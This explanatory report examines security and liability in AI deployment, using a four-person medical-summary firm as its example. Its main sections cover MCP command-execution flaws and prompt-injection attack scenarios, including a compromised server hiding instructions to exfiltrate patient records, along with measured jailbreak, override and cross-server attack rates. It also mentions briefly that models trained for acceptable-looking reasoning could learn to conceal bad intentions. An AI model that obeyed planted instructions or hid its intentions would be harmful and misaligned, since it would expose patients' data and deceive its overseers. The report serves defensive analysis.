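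In the four-person firm's product, the host is the summary tool, and the server is a small program that can read and write patients' records. When a visit ends, the model sends a request for the doctor's notes, the client passes it to the server, and the server fetches the notes. The model then writes its summary and sends a request for the server to save it.

A server can run elsewhere and communicate over the web, or it can run on the same machine as the host. The host normally starts a local server itself, and the two exchange text through standard input and output, or stdio. The dispute was about the host starting the server.

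Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic still maintains the official software kits, which contain ready-made code for building hosts and servers. The foundation therefore governs the standard, but Anthropic maintains much of the code developers use to work with it.

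In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Amazon had contributed one of the first official extensions, and Google and Microsoft were building products on the protocol. The project therefore has more resources than an unpaid maintainer working in the evenings.

### What the specification requires

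Like many internet standards, the MCP specification uses capitalized keywords to distinguish requirements from advice. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and OPTIONAL marks a free choice. The words have these specific meanings only when capitalized.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Specification* (November 2025) states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Because the "must" is in lower case, it isn't binding under the specification's own rule. The same page also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent and access controls into their applications.

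The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol sets out more detailed duties in *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization* (2026). The protocol's official guidance, *Security Best Practices*, adds rules for servers that run on the user's machine.

| Safeguard | Whose task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Check tool inputs, control access and limit the rate of requests | Server | Required |
| Use the protocol's authorization system at all | Both | Optional |
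| Accept only access tokens meant for this server | Server | Required if it uses that system |
| Let a person refuse a tool request | Host | Recommended |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Recommended |
| Log the use of tools | Client | Recommended |
| Show the full command and get approval before a one-click local installation | Client | Required |
| Run local servers in a sandbox with few privileges | Client | Recommended |

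MCP has some binding security requirements, as the table shows, although *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for internet engineers, maintains that it has none. But even a binding requirement may have little effect if nobody can tell whether a developer has met it. A client can reject a message that lacks a required field, but it can't verify that the server checked its inputs. The server, in turn, can't verify whether a doctor saw a confirmation box or the host approved everything for her.

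The maintainers are therefore right that messages alone can't guarantee consent, which is the end-to-end argument applied to agents. But they also publish the kits, and code in a kit can block an action until a developer or user agrees to it.

### OX Security's report

In April 2026, OX Security reported that the official MCP kits could run commands their users never intended. To start a local server, an application gives the kit a command, which the computer runs. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the application receives an error, but only after the command has run.

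This is harmless when the application's developer wrote the command. It becomes dangerous when a stranger can influence the command, for example through a settings page open to the internet, a malicious listing in a directory of MCP servers, or hidden text that leads a coding assistant to change its own settings.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that the affected software had more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. These are OX's own figures, and the largest are the least informative, because one developer's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times, and the upper estimate of vulnerable instances is almost 30 times the number of publicly accessible servers OX counted.

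The tests are better evidence. OX's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers. They also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine published it. Bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that GitHub was the only directory to reject it.

OX proposed several remedies. The kits could start only servers a developer had listed in advance, or accept only approved commands. They could run local servers in a sandbox, or require developers to switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before using arbitrary commands. Directories could adopt common standards for verifying what they list.

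Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes its statement to OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic's reason was that the user has to approve the change to the settings file. It later updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio connections and to emphasise that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX objected that MCP "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer", according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

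Anthropic's answer fits a programmer who is asked to approve a change on her own computer, but not a public web service, where the person changing the settings may be the attacker and the service's owner never sees an approval request. OX also found one coding tool that made the change and ran the command without asking for approval.

### The case for leaving the kits alone

The fullest defence came from Hirschberg (2026), the chief technology officer of ARMO, a security company that competes with OX. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* accepts that the research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs, but denies that the protocol is flawed. Local launching exists to run programs, it argues, and programmers' tools have long read commands from files and run them. The package installer npm can run a script that comes with a package, and the notebook software Jupyter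 has started programs from a similar settings file since about 2015.

Hirschberg distinguishes between a feature that runs commands and a fault that lets an outsider reach that feature. Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, runs certain scripts on purpose, but in 2024 researchers found a vulnerability that let a malicious project plant a script where Git would run it. On this view, the vulnerability was in the products that let strangers choose the command, not in MCP. Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited the MCP server that ships with the product CISO Assistant, also concluded that OX's technical finding was narrower than its headline.

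Another argument is that filtering would either break the function or achieve nothing. Developers start their servers in many ways, so a strict filter would block legitimate commands. An attacker could also publish a server that starts with an ordinary command but contains harmful code. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presents this as Anthropic's strongest technical reply. Jake Moore of the security company ESET, who criticized the design, told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested that no easy fix would preserve the function.

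The argument is right about malicious servers. A malicious server is harmful whatever command starts it, so the useful safeguards are a directory that reviews its listings and a sandbox that limits the damage. A list of approved commands offers less protection than it seems to, because some ordinary commands exist to download and run other programs. One of the ten vulnerabilities OX itself listed involved a product whose list of approved commands an attacker could bypass.

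But the argument is weaker for web applications whose owners never meant to let visitors start programs. OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan suggested to bdtechtalks that the kits should block arbitrary commands by default and let developers who need them turn them on with a setting whose name makes the danger clear.

A kit can't distinguish the developer's commands from a stranger's, much as a model can't distinguish an honest request for an email from a fraudster's. The developer usually knows where a command came from, and the setting would make her think about it. Some developers would switch the setting on without thinking, but a colleague or an automated tool could then find it easily in the code.

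### Secure defaults in other tools

Hirschberg compares how firmly different tools ask before they run commands from a file:

| Tool | What the user has to approve | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which loads settings for a project | The file's exact contents, again after every edit | Strong |
| MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor | Each server, followed by a restart | Medium |
| Automatic tasks in the code editor VS Code | Each project folder, once | Medium |
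| npm's installation scripts | Nothing, unless the user has turned scripts off | Weak |
| Start-up commands for VS Code's development containers | Nothing | None |

He suggests that MCP and the other tools could copy direnv. Direnv's default is secure without being restrictive. A developer can still run any command, but a change she hasn't seen can't take effect.

npm shows what a weak default can cost. In September and November 2025 a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, used npm's installation scripts to spread through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg rates recent versions of pnpm, a competing installer, as stronger, and recommends using it with a list of packages whose scripts may run. The two installers do much the same job, so npm's weaker protection is a choice and not a technical necessity.

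This weakens the defence that other tools behave like MCP. If npm's default is poor, that is a reason to improve npm. Hirschberg himself also points out that the designers of older tools assumed a person would read the file before the computer acted on it, but an AI agent can write such a file after reading a malicious web page. He concludes that every tool of this kind needs stronger protection, and that the problem belongs to the whole software industry. Even so, MCP's designers have less excuse than most for relying on the old assumption, because they built it for AI agents.

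MCP's maintainers had already adopted one secure default. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that is now final, requires any client offering one-click installation of a local server to show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to agree. VS Code and Cursor did this before the proposal, and existing servers needed no changes.

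Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway, and that some clients may implement the rule badly. The rule also covers only one-click installation, so it doesn't protect a web service with an exposed settings page. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that a protocol's maintainers shouldn't tell applications how to behave.

### One change upstream or thousands downstream

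OX argues that a single change to the official kits would instantly protect every product built on them. "Instantly" is an exaggeration, because each product's developer would still have to install the new version. Developers who wrote their own code for starting servers would gain nothing.

The comparison still favours a change upstream, mainly because many developers will never hear about the problem. Smimite offers an audit of an MCP server that takes about ten minutes. If 10,000 teams each did something similar, they would spend roughly 1,700 hours, a modest total. But if a fifth of them never learned that they needed to, 2,000 products would go unchecked. A safe default in the kit would protect those 2,000 teams once they updated, whether or not they had heard of OX.

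The downstream response seems to have been uneven. OX's list showed three of the ten vulnerabilities as patched, one with the status "warning" and six as reported but not yet fixed. The list dates from the time of publication and leaves out later fixes, so it makes developers look slow and is weak evidence of how many eventually fixed their products.

An upstream change would also create work for some developers. If 500 of the 10,000 products legitimately needed to build commands while they run, and each team took half a day to find and test the new setting, they would lose 250 working days in total. That might be worthwhile if the default prevented even one serious break-in at a company holding patients' records, but those 500 teams would be doing extra work for a safeguard that mostly helps others.

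"Upstream" can mean several parties. OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a research tool that connects to MCP through code from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The researchers suspected LangChain until they traced the behaviour to Anthropic's kit. When they reported it, LangChain also called the behaviour expected and said that an application's developer must check its inputs.

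LangChain didn't write the underlying code, but it could have blocked arbitrary commands in its own connector without waiting for Anthropic. That change would have reached more products than a change by GPT Researcher, though fewer than one by Anthropic. Any of the three could have added a safeguard, but Anthropic and LangChain left it to GPT Researcher.

### Weaknesses that better applications may not cure

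The April dispute concerned code that an application's developer could repair alone. A paper published three months earlier examined weaknesses in the protocol itself. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, identified three in an early version of MCP:

- A server described its own abilities, and the client had no independent way to check the description.
- A feature called sampling let a server ask the host's model for text, and the server could present its request as though the user had written it.
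- Nothing in the protocol kept servers apart, so an answer from one could influence what the model asked another to do.

Suppose the firm's tool uses one server for patients' records and another for drug information. An attacker who takes over the drug server could hide an instruction in its next answer, telling the model to fetch a patient's record and include it in a follow-up question to the drug server. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. The attacker could get the record this way even though the records server followed its own rules.

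Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 adapted from existing tests and 137 written specifically for MCP. They used five servers and three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). For comparison, they connected the same tools to the models without MCP. They then repeated the tests with an extension they had designed, in which servers carry certificates stating what they may do, messages are signed, and the user must approve any flow of data between servers.

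| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | With MCP and the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated answer from a tool | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Misuse of sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The risk grew with the number of connections. When an attacker controlled one server, attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time if that server was the only one connected and 78.3 percent if five were connected. A standing instruction telling the model not to pass data between servers without permission reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3 to 47.2 percent. An ordinary deployer could easily write such an instruction, but it would stop less than a quarter of these attacks.

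Maloyan and Namiot conclude that better implementation alone can't fix these weaknesses. Their experiment supports this only in part, because they built the extension as an addition to the client. A host's maker could presumably add some of the same protection without anybody's permission, for example by labelling text that came from a server or asking before data moves between servers. But none of the three hosts in the study labelled such text. A host's maker can't provide certificates on its own, because a host can't check a certificate unless a trusted authority issues it.

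Separating servers also makes agents less useful. With no barrier, agents completed 94.2 percent of their tasks. Asking the user about each flow of data between servers lowered this to 87.4 percent and cut the success rate of cross-server attacks to 31.7 percent. Forbidding these flows cut it to 8.7 percent, but agents completed only 61.8 percent of their tasks. The extension supposedly asks the user by default, yet the paper reports an attack success rate of 8.7 percent for it, which is the figure for a complete ban. The extension may therefore protect less, or interfere more with agents' tasks, than the overall result suggests.

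The paper has other limits. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist hidden instructions better. Five servers are a small sample, and the researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the extension and tried to defeat it. They also assumed that users read every request for approval, but a busy doctor may soon click "allow" out of habit. The comparison with direct connections is more informative than the exact percentages, because both setups used the same tools, models and attacks.

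Some risks span more than one protocol. Syed describes how an attacker could use MCP to influence an agent that then delegates work to a second agent through a separate standard, Agent-to-Agent (A2A). The second agent may trust the first and act on its behalf. Neither MCP's maintainers nor A2A's can fix this alone.

### The July 2026 revision

MCP's maintainers published a major revision on 28 July 2026. In earlier versions, a client and server could open a session, and the client attached the session's ID to each later request. An attacker who stole the ID might be able to pose as the user. The revision removed these sessions, so each request is now self-contained.

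According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision also made several login checks compulsory. If the login service identifies itself in its reply, the client must confirm that it is the expected one before continuing. A client must not use credentials from one login service with another. Servers can now ask the user for information only in response to a client's request.

Before the final release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri analyzed these changes for the internet security company Akamai in *The New MCP Specification*. They agreed that the changes would remove some long-standing risks, but warned that developers would now have to make security decisions that were previously built into the protocol. Akamai sells protection against such risks, so it has an interest in stressing them, but the analysis's main example is easy to check.

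Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something gives the client a label, called a handle, which the client sends back later. Suppose the firm's server gives a doctor the handle "visit-1042" for a patient's open record. If the server accepts any valid handle from anyone, a user at another practice could try "visit-1043" and read a stranger's notes. The official guidance forbids servers to treat a handle as proof of identity, but it only recommends making handles unpredictable and tying each one to a particular user. The firm has to write the code for both of these protections.

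The firm has to decide which practice may open which record, but it doesn't have to invent the method. The official kits could tie each handle to the logged-in user by default, much as Moors suggested supplying difficult network functions in ready-made libraries.

The revision also began to retire three features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. One is sampling, which was behind the most successful attacks in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. Retiring it should make MCP safer. But sampling let a server use the host's model without a contract or payment of its own, and noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out that whoever builds the server must now take on that responsibility and expense.

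The other two are logging and roots, a feature for telling servers which folders they should work in. Developers are to use ordinary logging software and set folder boundaries in each server's configuration. A writer on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog welcomed this as MCP "narrowing its responsibilities", arguing that other systems already do these jobs well.

McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, also on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, argues that the revision makes security easier to manage. Since each request now carries the information needed to judge it, a company can send all its MCP traffic through one checkpoint and apply the same rules everywhere. McLuckie advises companies to list every server they use, centralise permissions, give agents less power than the people they act for, and reject malformed requests before they reach anything important. Another post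 on the blog describes how GitHub gives an agent's MCP server read-only access and sends any changes through a separate process with its own permissions.

This is good advice for a company with a platform team, staff who run shared systems for its other developers. A bank may well be safer under the new arrangement, because it can do centrally what dozens of its teams used to do separately. The four-person firm has no such team and gains much less from the checkpoint, but it has the same new duty to protect its handles.

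The revision did not settle the April dispute. Its official list of changes does not include a block on arbitrary commands, mandatory sandboxes for local servers, or the kind of certificates or barriers between servers that Maloyan and Namiot proposed. The maintainers' current guidance still describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable".

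## What deployers know, control and can afford

When OX Security reported that MCP's official kits could run a stranger's commands, Anthropic and LangChain both answered that application developers must secure their own code. This is reasonable only if those developers know what to check, control the parts that need changing and can pay for the work. They also have to do this work separately in thousands of products. A bank and a four-person firm differ greatly in their ability to do it, though a bank may know less about its models than its size suggests.

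### What developers publish about their models

A deployer that didn't train a model learns about its faults from the developer or has to find them itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers disclose about their flagship models. It scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how the company built the model, the model itself and how the model is used after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and for the other six the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time, and the companies could then ask for corrections.

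The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average a year earlier was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter and scored a different group of companies. But some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it used in training.

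Companies disclosed 75 percent of the information the index covers on safeguards for use after release, such as recommended filters and instructions for responsible use. They disclosed only 32 percent on the model's risks and 37 percent on safeguards inside the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards work, but none gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat those tests. A deployer therefore usually gets advice without the evidence to judge whether it is sufficient.

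The four-person firm downloaded its model, so the most relevant scores are those of the five companies whose flagship models had open weights:

| Developer | Risks | Safeguards inside the model | Safeguards for use after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 40% |

These figures measure disclosure, so a company can score well by being frank about a poor safeguard. But they do show that open weights don't guarantee that a deployer is well informed, and that a firm can learn much more from some suppliers than from others. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information. If so, a small firm can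 benefit from larger customers' demands, because it can read what IBM publishes without negotiating for it.

Even a developer that scores as well as IBM might not tell the deployer how often its model omits allergies, because none of the 100 indicators concerns a particular task such as summarizing a doctor's notes. Developers also know little about deployers. IBM and Writer, another company that sells to businesses, disclosed that they lacked important information about how much their customers use their models and for what.

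### Missing information about agents

Deployers that buy a ready-made agent often know even less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked up 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. Eight of the facts concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

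An agent's tools, memory and permissions can make it dangerous even if the model did well when tested on its own. For example, a developer may know how often a model obeys malicious instructions but not whether a customer has given it access to patients' records.

Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, even though companies that sell to businesses are the most open about their models. The researchers found no information for 66 percent of these agents' safety entries, compared with 44 percent for chat agents. One possible explanation is that business customers ask mainly about data security. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms tended to present safety in terms of compliance certificates and data protection. Such a certificate may show that a company stores medical records securely, but not whether an agent summarizes them correctly.

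HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, lets customers build agents by filling in templates. Agents ask for approval by default, but one that starts automatically when data changes can act without approval. HubSpot had an outside company test its security but published neither the method nor the results. Researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do, and its customers can't inspect the OpenAI model behind the product, so neither can judge the whole system.

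The researchers didn't test any agents, and a blank entry means only that they found nothing public. A bank may be able to see a supplier's test results under a confidentiality agreement, but a four-person firm is less likely to get that access. The index also leaves out specialised agents and development frameworks, so it gives no direct evidence about products like the firm's.

### Control over hosted and open-weight models

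How much a deployer can do about a fault depends heavily on where the model runs.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the deployer's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | Outputs and whatever the provider publishes | The weights as well, but usually not the training data |
| **Change** | Instructions and settings, and sometimes fine-tuning on the provider's terms | Anything, including the safety training |
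| **Monitor** | Its own product, while the provider may also watch for misuse | Everything on its own computers, with nobody else watching |
| **Withdraw or repair** | It can stop using the model, but the provider decides when to update or retire it | It can keep or delete its copy, but has to install every fix itself |

A hosted model saves a small firm some work, as long as the provider tells it about changes. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a change log. But six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, didn't explain how they number versions and retire old ones, so a customer may find it hard to know which version it tested. With open weights, a firm can tell which version it tested, but later changes to the model can weaken its built-in safeguards, and the original developer won't notice.

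OpenAI describes this trade-off in the model card for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Since OpenAI can't change or recall downloaded copies, some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the ones it puts around its hosted models. The card gives them several more specific instructions:

- Use the message format that OpenAI used in training, and remove the model's old reasoning from long conversations.
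- Don't show users the model's reasoning without filtering, moderating or summarizing it, because it may contain invented or unacceptable material.
- Fine-tune the model if it proves too easy to jailbreak.
- Don't treat the model as a substitute for a medical professional or use it to diagnose or treat disease.

The model's reasoning may be unsuitable for users because OpenAI chose not to train it to look acceptable. OpenAI feared that such training would teach a model to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. Deployers can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, but their own staff have to build the monitor.

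Hardware also affects how much control a deployer gets. The smaller gpt-oss model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one needs a specialised processor with 80 gigabytes. OpenAI compared both with o4-mini, which it hosts itself:

| Test (higher is better) | Smaller gpt-oss | Larger gpt-oss | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting users who try to override a standing instruction | 63.9% | 78.0% | 91.7% |
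| Keeping its standing instructions secret | 88.1% | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Realistic conversations about health | 42.5% | 57.6% | 50.1% |

In the first test, users overrode the smaller model's instruction about 36 percent of the time, more than four times as often as with o4-mini. A firm that can afford only a laptop would therefore have weaker control over its product than one that rents a hosted model. But the larger open model did better than o4-mini on health, so open weights aren't worse in every respect. The firm could rent a computer big enough for the larger model, although patients' data would then leave its premises.

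These are OpenAI's own tests of its 2025 models, and newer models may follow instructions better. The health test also used conversations, not summaries of doctors' notes. The card gives mixed guidance on medical use. OpenAI promotes the models' health scores and hopes the models will widen access to health information, but warns against using them for treatment. A summary tool falls between those two uses. It doesn't prescribe anything, but the second doctor relied on its summary when he prescribed penicillin.

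### The price of a useful test

The firm can't afford to end its dependence by training its own model. IBM told Wan and colleagues that Granite 3 8B, a small model by current standards, cost about $10 million to build. Testing another company's model is much cheaper, but the cost depends on how rare the errors are.

Suppose the firm wants to be 95 percent confident that its model omits allergies from fewer than 1 percent of summaries. It needs to test the model on about 300 notes that mention an allergy, and the model must include the allergy in every summary. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass this test only about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the firm needs about 3,000 notes. If each note takes five minutes to check, the smaller test takes 25 hours and the larger one takes 250.

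If the firm's four people work a combined 6,400 hours a year, the longer test would take about 4 percent of their time, and they might have to repeat it for each new version of the model. At a bank with its own testing department, the same test would take a very small share of staff time.

Now suppose 200 small firms use the same model for clinical notes. If each runs the longer test, they spend 50,000 hours in total. If the developer runs it once and each firm runs only the shorter test on its own customers' notes, the total falls by almost 90 percent, to 5,250 hours. The firms' tests are still worthwhile because doctors' practices write notes differently and each firm's software may introduce its own errors. This saving depends on the developer publishing its result, and most developers in the transparency index didn't publish risks.

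### Contracts and insurance

Developers have financial reasons to publish some things and withhold others. All 13 companies in the index published their terms of use, which help determine who is liable when something goes wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that these terms can help a developer defend itself in court, while publishing a model's risks could make lawsuits more likely.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software "as is". Anyone who passes the software on may offer customers a warranty, but must then protect the original contributors against claims that arise from that warranty. If a small firm guaranteed a tool built on gpt-oss to a hospital, and the hospital sued OpenAI because of that guarantee, the firm would have to cover OpenAI's losses.

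Contracts for hosted software often cap the supplier's liability, commonly at the amount the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the firm pays a provider €6,000 a year, and a faulty update leaves the firm owing an injured patient €200,000. Under such a cap, the firm could recover at most 3 percent of that sum from the provider. A bank that spends €5 million a year could recover up to €5 million under the same clause, and it could probably negotiate a higher cap.

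Providers sometimes accept their customers' losses. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and other large providers have promised to defend paying business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output, partly because customers were reluctant to buy without that protection. The promises don't cover injuries, but they show that a developer can take on a downstream risk when enough valuable customers demand it.

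Insurance could protect both the firm and the patient, but the firm would need professional or product liability cover that doesn't exclude AI. Cyber insurance is mainly for attacks and data breaches, and a missing allergy involves neither. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 47 percent of businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, including 55 percent of small businesses and 61 percent of medium ones. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability insurance. Figures are lacking on how many insurers use this wording and how many small AI companies have cover for a harmful output.

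### How many businesses manage AI risks

Official surveys give some idea of how many businesses would do the safety work if it were left to them. In the breaches survey, 31 percent of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24 percent of those had any practices for managing its security risks. The survey's other estimates imply a population of about 1.4 million businesses, so roughly 330,000 were using, adopting or considering AI without such practices. The number already using AI without them was smaller, because some of the 330,000 had not started.

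Other precautions were more common at larger businesses, though the survey's summary doesn't break down the AI figure by size. Among micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, 12 percent reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 22 percent of small businesses, 30 percent of medium ones and 48 percent of large ones. Similarly, 21 percent of micro businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 57 percent of medium businesses and 76 percent of large ones.

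A four-person firm is much less likely than a large company to check its suppliers or plan for an emergency. But about half of the large companies didn't review their immediate suppliers either, although most could presumably have afforded to. A deployer that is able to do safety work may therefore still not do it.

Another British survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, is more encouraging. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. About 16 percent used AI, from 14 percent of micro businesses to 36 percent of large ones. Of the businesses using AI, 84 percent said people did at least some work checking or contributing to its output, 67 percent described this human involvement as significant, and 2 percent reported none.

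Both surveys could be right, because an employee may correct an AI-written letter at a business that has no security procedure for AI. But the answers come from the person responsible for technology, who may not know how carefully colleagues check AI output, or that some of them use AI without permission. The adoption survey also excluded businesses with fewer than five employees and most of the health sector, so it would have left out the four-person firm and its customers. In-house development was uncommon among the businesses that used AI, so the survey provides little evidence about firms that build products with it.

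Counts of servers open to the internet are less useful for judging deployers' capacity. OX Security's figure of more than 7,000 counts a bank's server and a student's the same way.

Far fewer companies develop models than deploy them. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

### Free tools and outside help

Deployers' lack of capacity can be overstated. A doctor's practice knows which of its staff may see a record, and the firm whose product it uses knows which screen the doctor reads before she approves a summary. The model's developer cannot buy this knowledge. The firm can also change its product in an afternoon, whereas a bank may need months and several committees to change its own.

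Small deployers don't have to build every safeguard themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a free model that checks content against a policy the deployer writes in ordinary language, then gives a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends it when a deployer has too few examples to train its own filter, or when a careful answer matters more than a fast one. The download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says the model works across products "with minimal engineering". That is the vendor's claim, and a small firm would still have to test whether the model applies the firm's policy correctly.

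Other free tools detect malicious instructions or screen a model's answers. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) studied how to combine them around small models that run on a deployer's own machines. Their system uses existing kinds of safeguards to decide whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer and whether to release the answer.

In one experiment, researchers kept all the tools but stopped the final check from seeing the evidence that an earlier step had gathered. The accuracy of decisions to release an answer fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent. In the firm's case, a filter that reads only the finished summary will miss an omitted allergy, because the text still reads as fluent and harmless without it. To catch the omission, the filter also needs the doctor's notes.

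Free tools therefore reduce the cost of safety work, but someone still has to connect them properly. Zhou and colleagues also had their system record each decision, the rule behind it and the evidence it used, which could help the firm or a patient establish what went wrong. They tested single questions that a model answered from documents, so the results may not carry over to agents that take many steps. One of the researchers works for the chip maker AMD, which benefits when companies run models on their own computers.

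Small businesses can also buy help. In the breaches survey, 44 percent of micro businesses had an outside cyber security provider, up from 39 percent a year earlier. Such a provider can secure the firm's servers and passwords, but it may never have tested whether a model omits information.

### What the four-person firm can do about the missing allergy

Some of the firm's safeguards are much harder to provide than others. The table's judgments about cost are based on who has the necessary information and how many products could share the work. Nobody has published a survey of what the safeguards cost.

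| Safeguard | Can the firm provide it? | Who could do it most cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how often the model omits allergies | Partly, with a few hundred notes | The developer for a general rate, and the firm for its own customers' notes |
| Compare each summary with the patient's allergy list | Yes, with a simple program | The firm |
| Check each summary against the doctor's notes | Partly, with a free model and some testing | A toolmaker could build the check once, and the firm would connect it |
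| Limit which records the tool can reach | Yes | The framework's maintainers for the controls, and the firm for the settings |
| Make the doctor approve each summary | Yes, but only the doctor can read it carefully | The firm for the screen, and the practice for the doctor's time |
| Make the model obey standing instructions | Only partly | The developer |
| Keep logs | Yes | The framework's maintainers, by switching logging on by default |
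| Learn about faults and install fixes | Yes, if somebody tells it | The developer for the fix and the warning, and the firm for installation |
| Compensate an injured patient | No, beyond its €20,000 | An insurer |

The firm's best safeguard is probably the comparison with the allergy list, which needs no AI and costs very little. It would have caught the missing penicillin allergy if the allergy was already on the list. If the patient first mentioned it during the visit, it would be only in the doctor's notes, and the firm would need the harder check against those notes.

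A bank could provide almost everything in the table except the developer's training and the doctor's attention. The four-person firm can provide about half on its own. For most of the rest, it needs something that others could supply once for many firms, such as a published error rate, a cautious default or a tested tool.

A safer product makes a claim less likely but doesn't help the firm pay one. Before buying the tool, the practice can ask the firm for proof of insurance and check that the policy covers mistakes made by AI.

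## How rules on deployers change what developers do

Some safeguards that the four-person firm can't provide alone would be cheap for someone else to supply, but whether anyone does depends partly on the law. A company may do less to prevent an accident if it expects another company to prevent it or pay for it. Economists and lawyers studied this problem long before AI.

### The cheapest cost avoider

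In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to hold liable the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This is the least-cost-avoider principle that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. Liability gives that party a reason to weigh the cost of the harm against the cost of preventing it.

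Suppose 200 small firms use the same model to summarize doctors' notes, and summaries that leave out allergies cause €300,000 of harm a year. The developer could prevent nearly all of it by spending €40,000 a year on the model. The firms could get the same result if each spent €1,000 a year on a check, but that would cost €200,000 in total, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the errors occur because one firm's software cuts long notes short, only that firm can fix the fault, and it can do so cheaply.

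### The judgment-proof problem

Making the right party liable achieves little if that party can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Lawyers call them judgment-proof because a court can order them to pay more than they have.

The four-person firm has €20,000 and no insurance, and an injured patient could lose €200,000. If a better check cost €3,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such an injury from 4 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent an average of €6,000 of harm a year and be worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than €20,000, so the check would save it an average of only €600 a year, and owners who considered only their own money wouldn't buy it.

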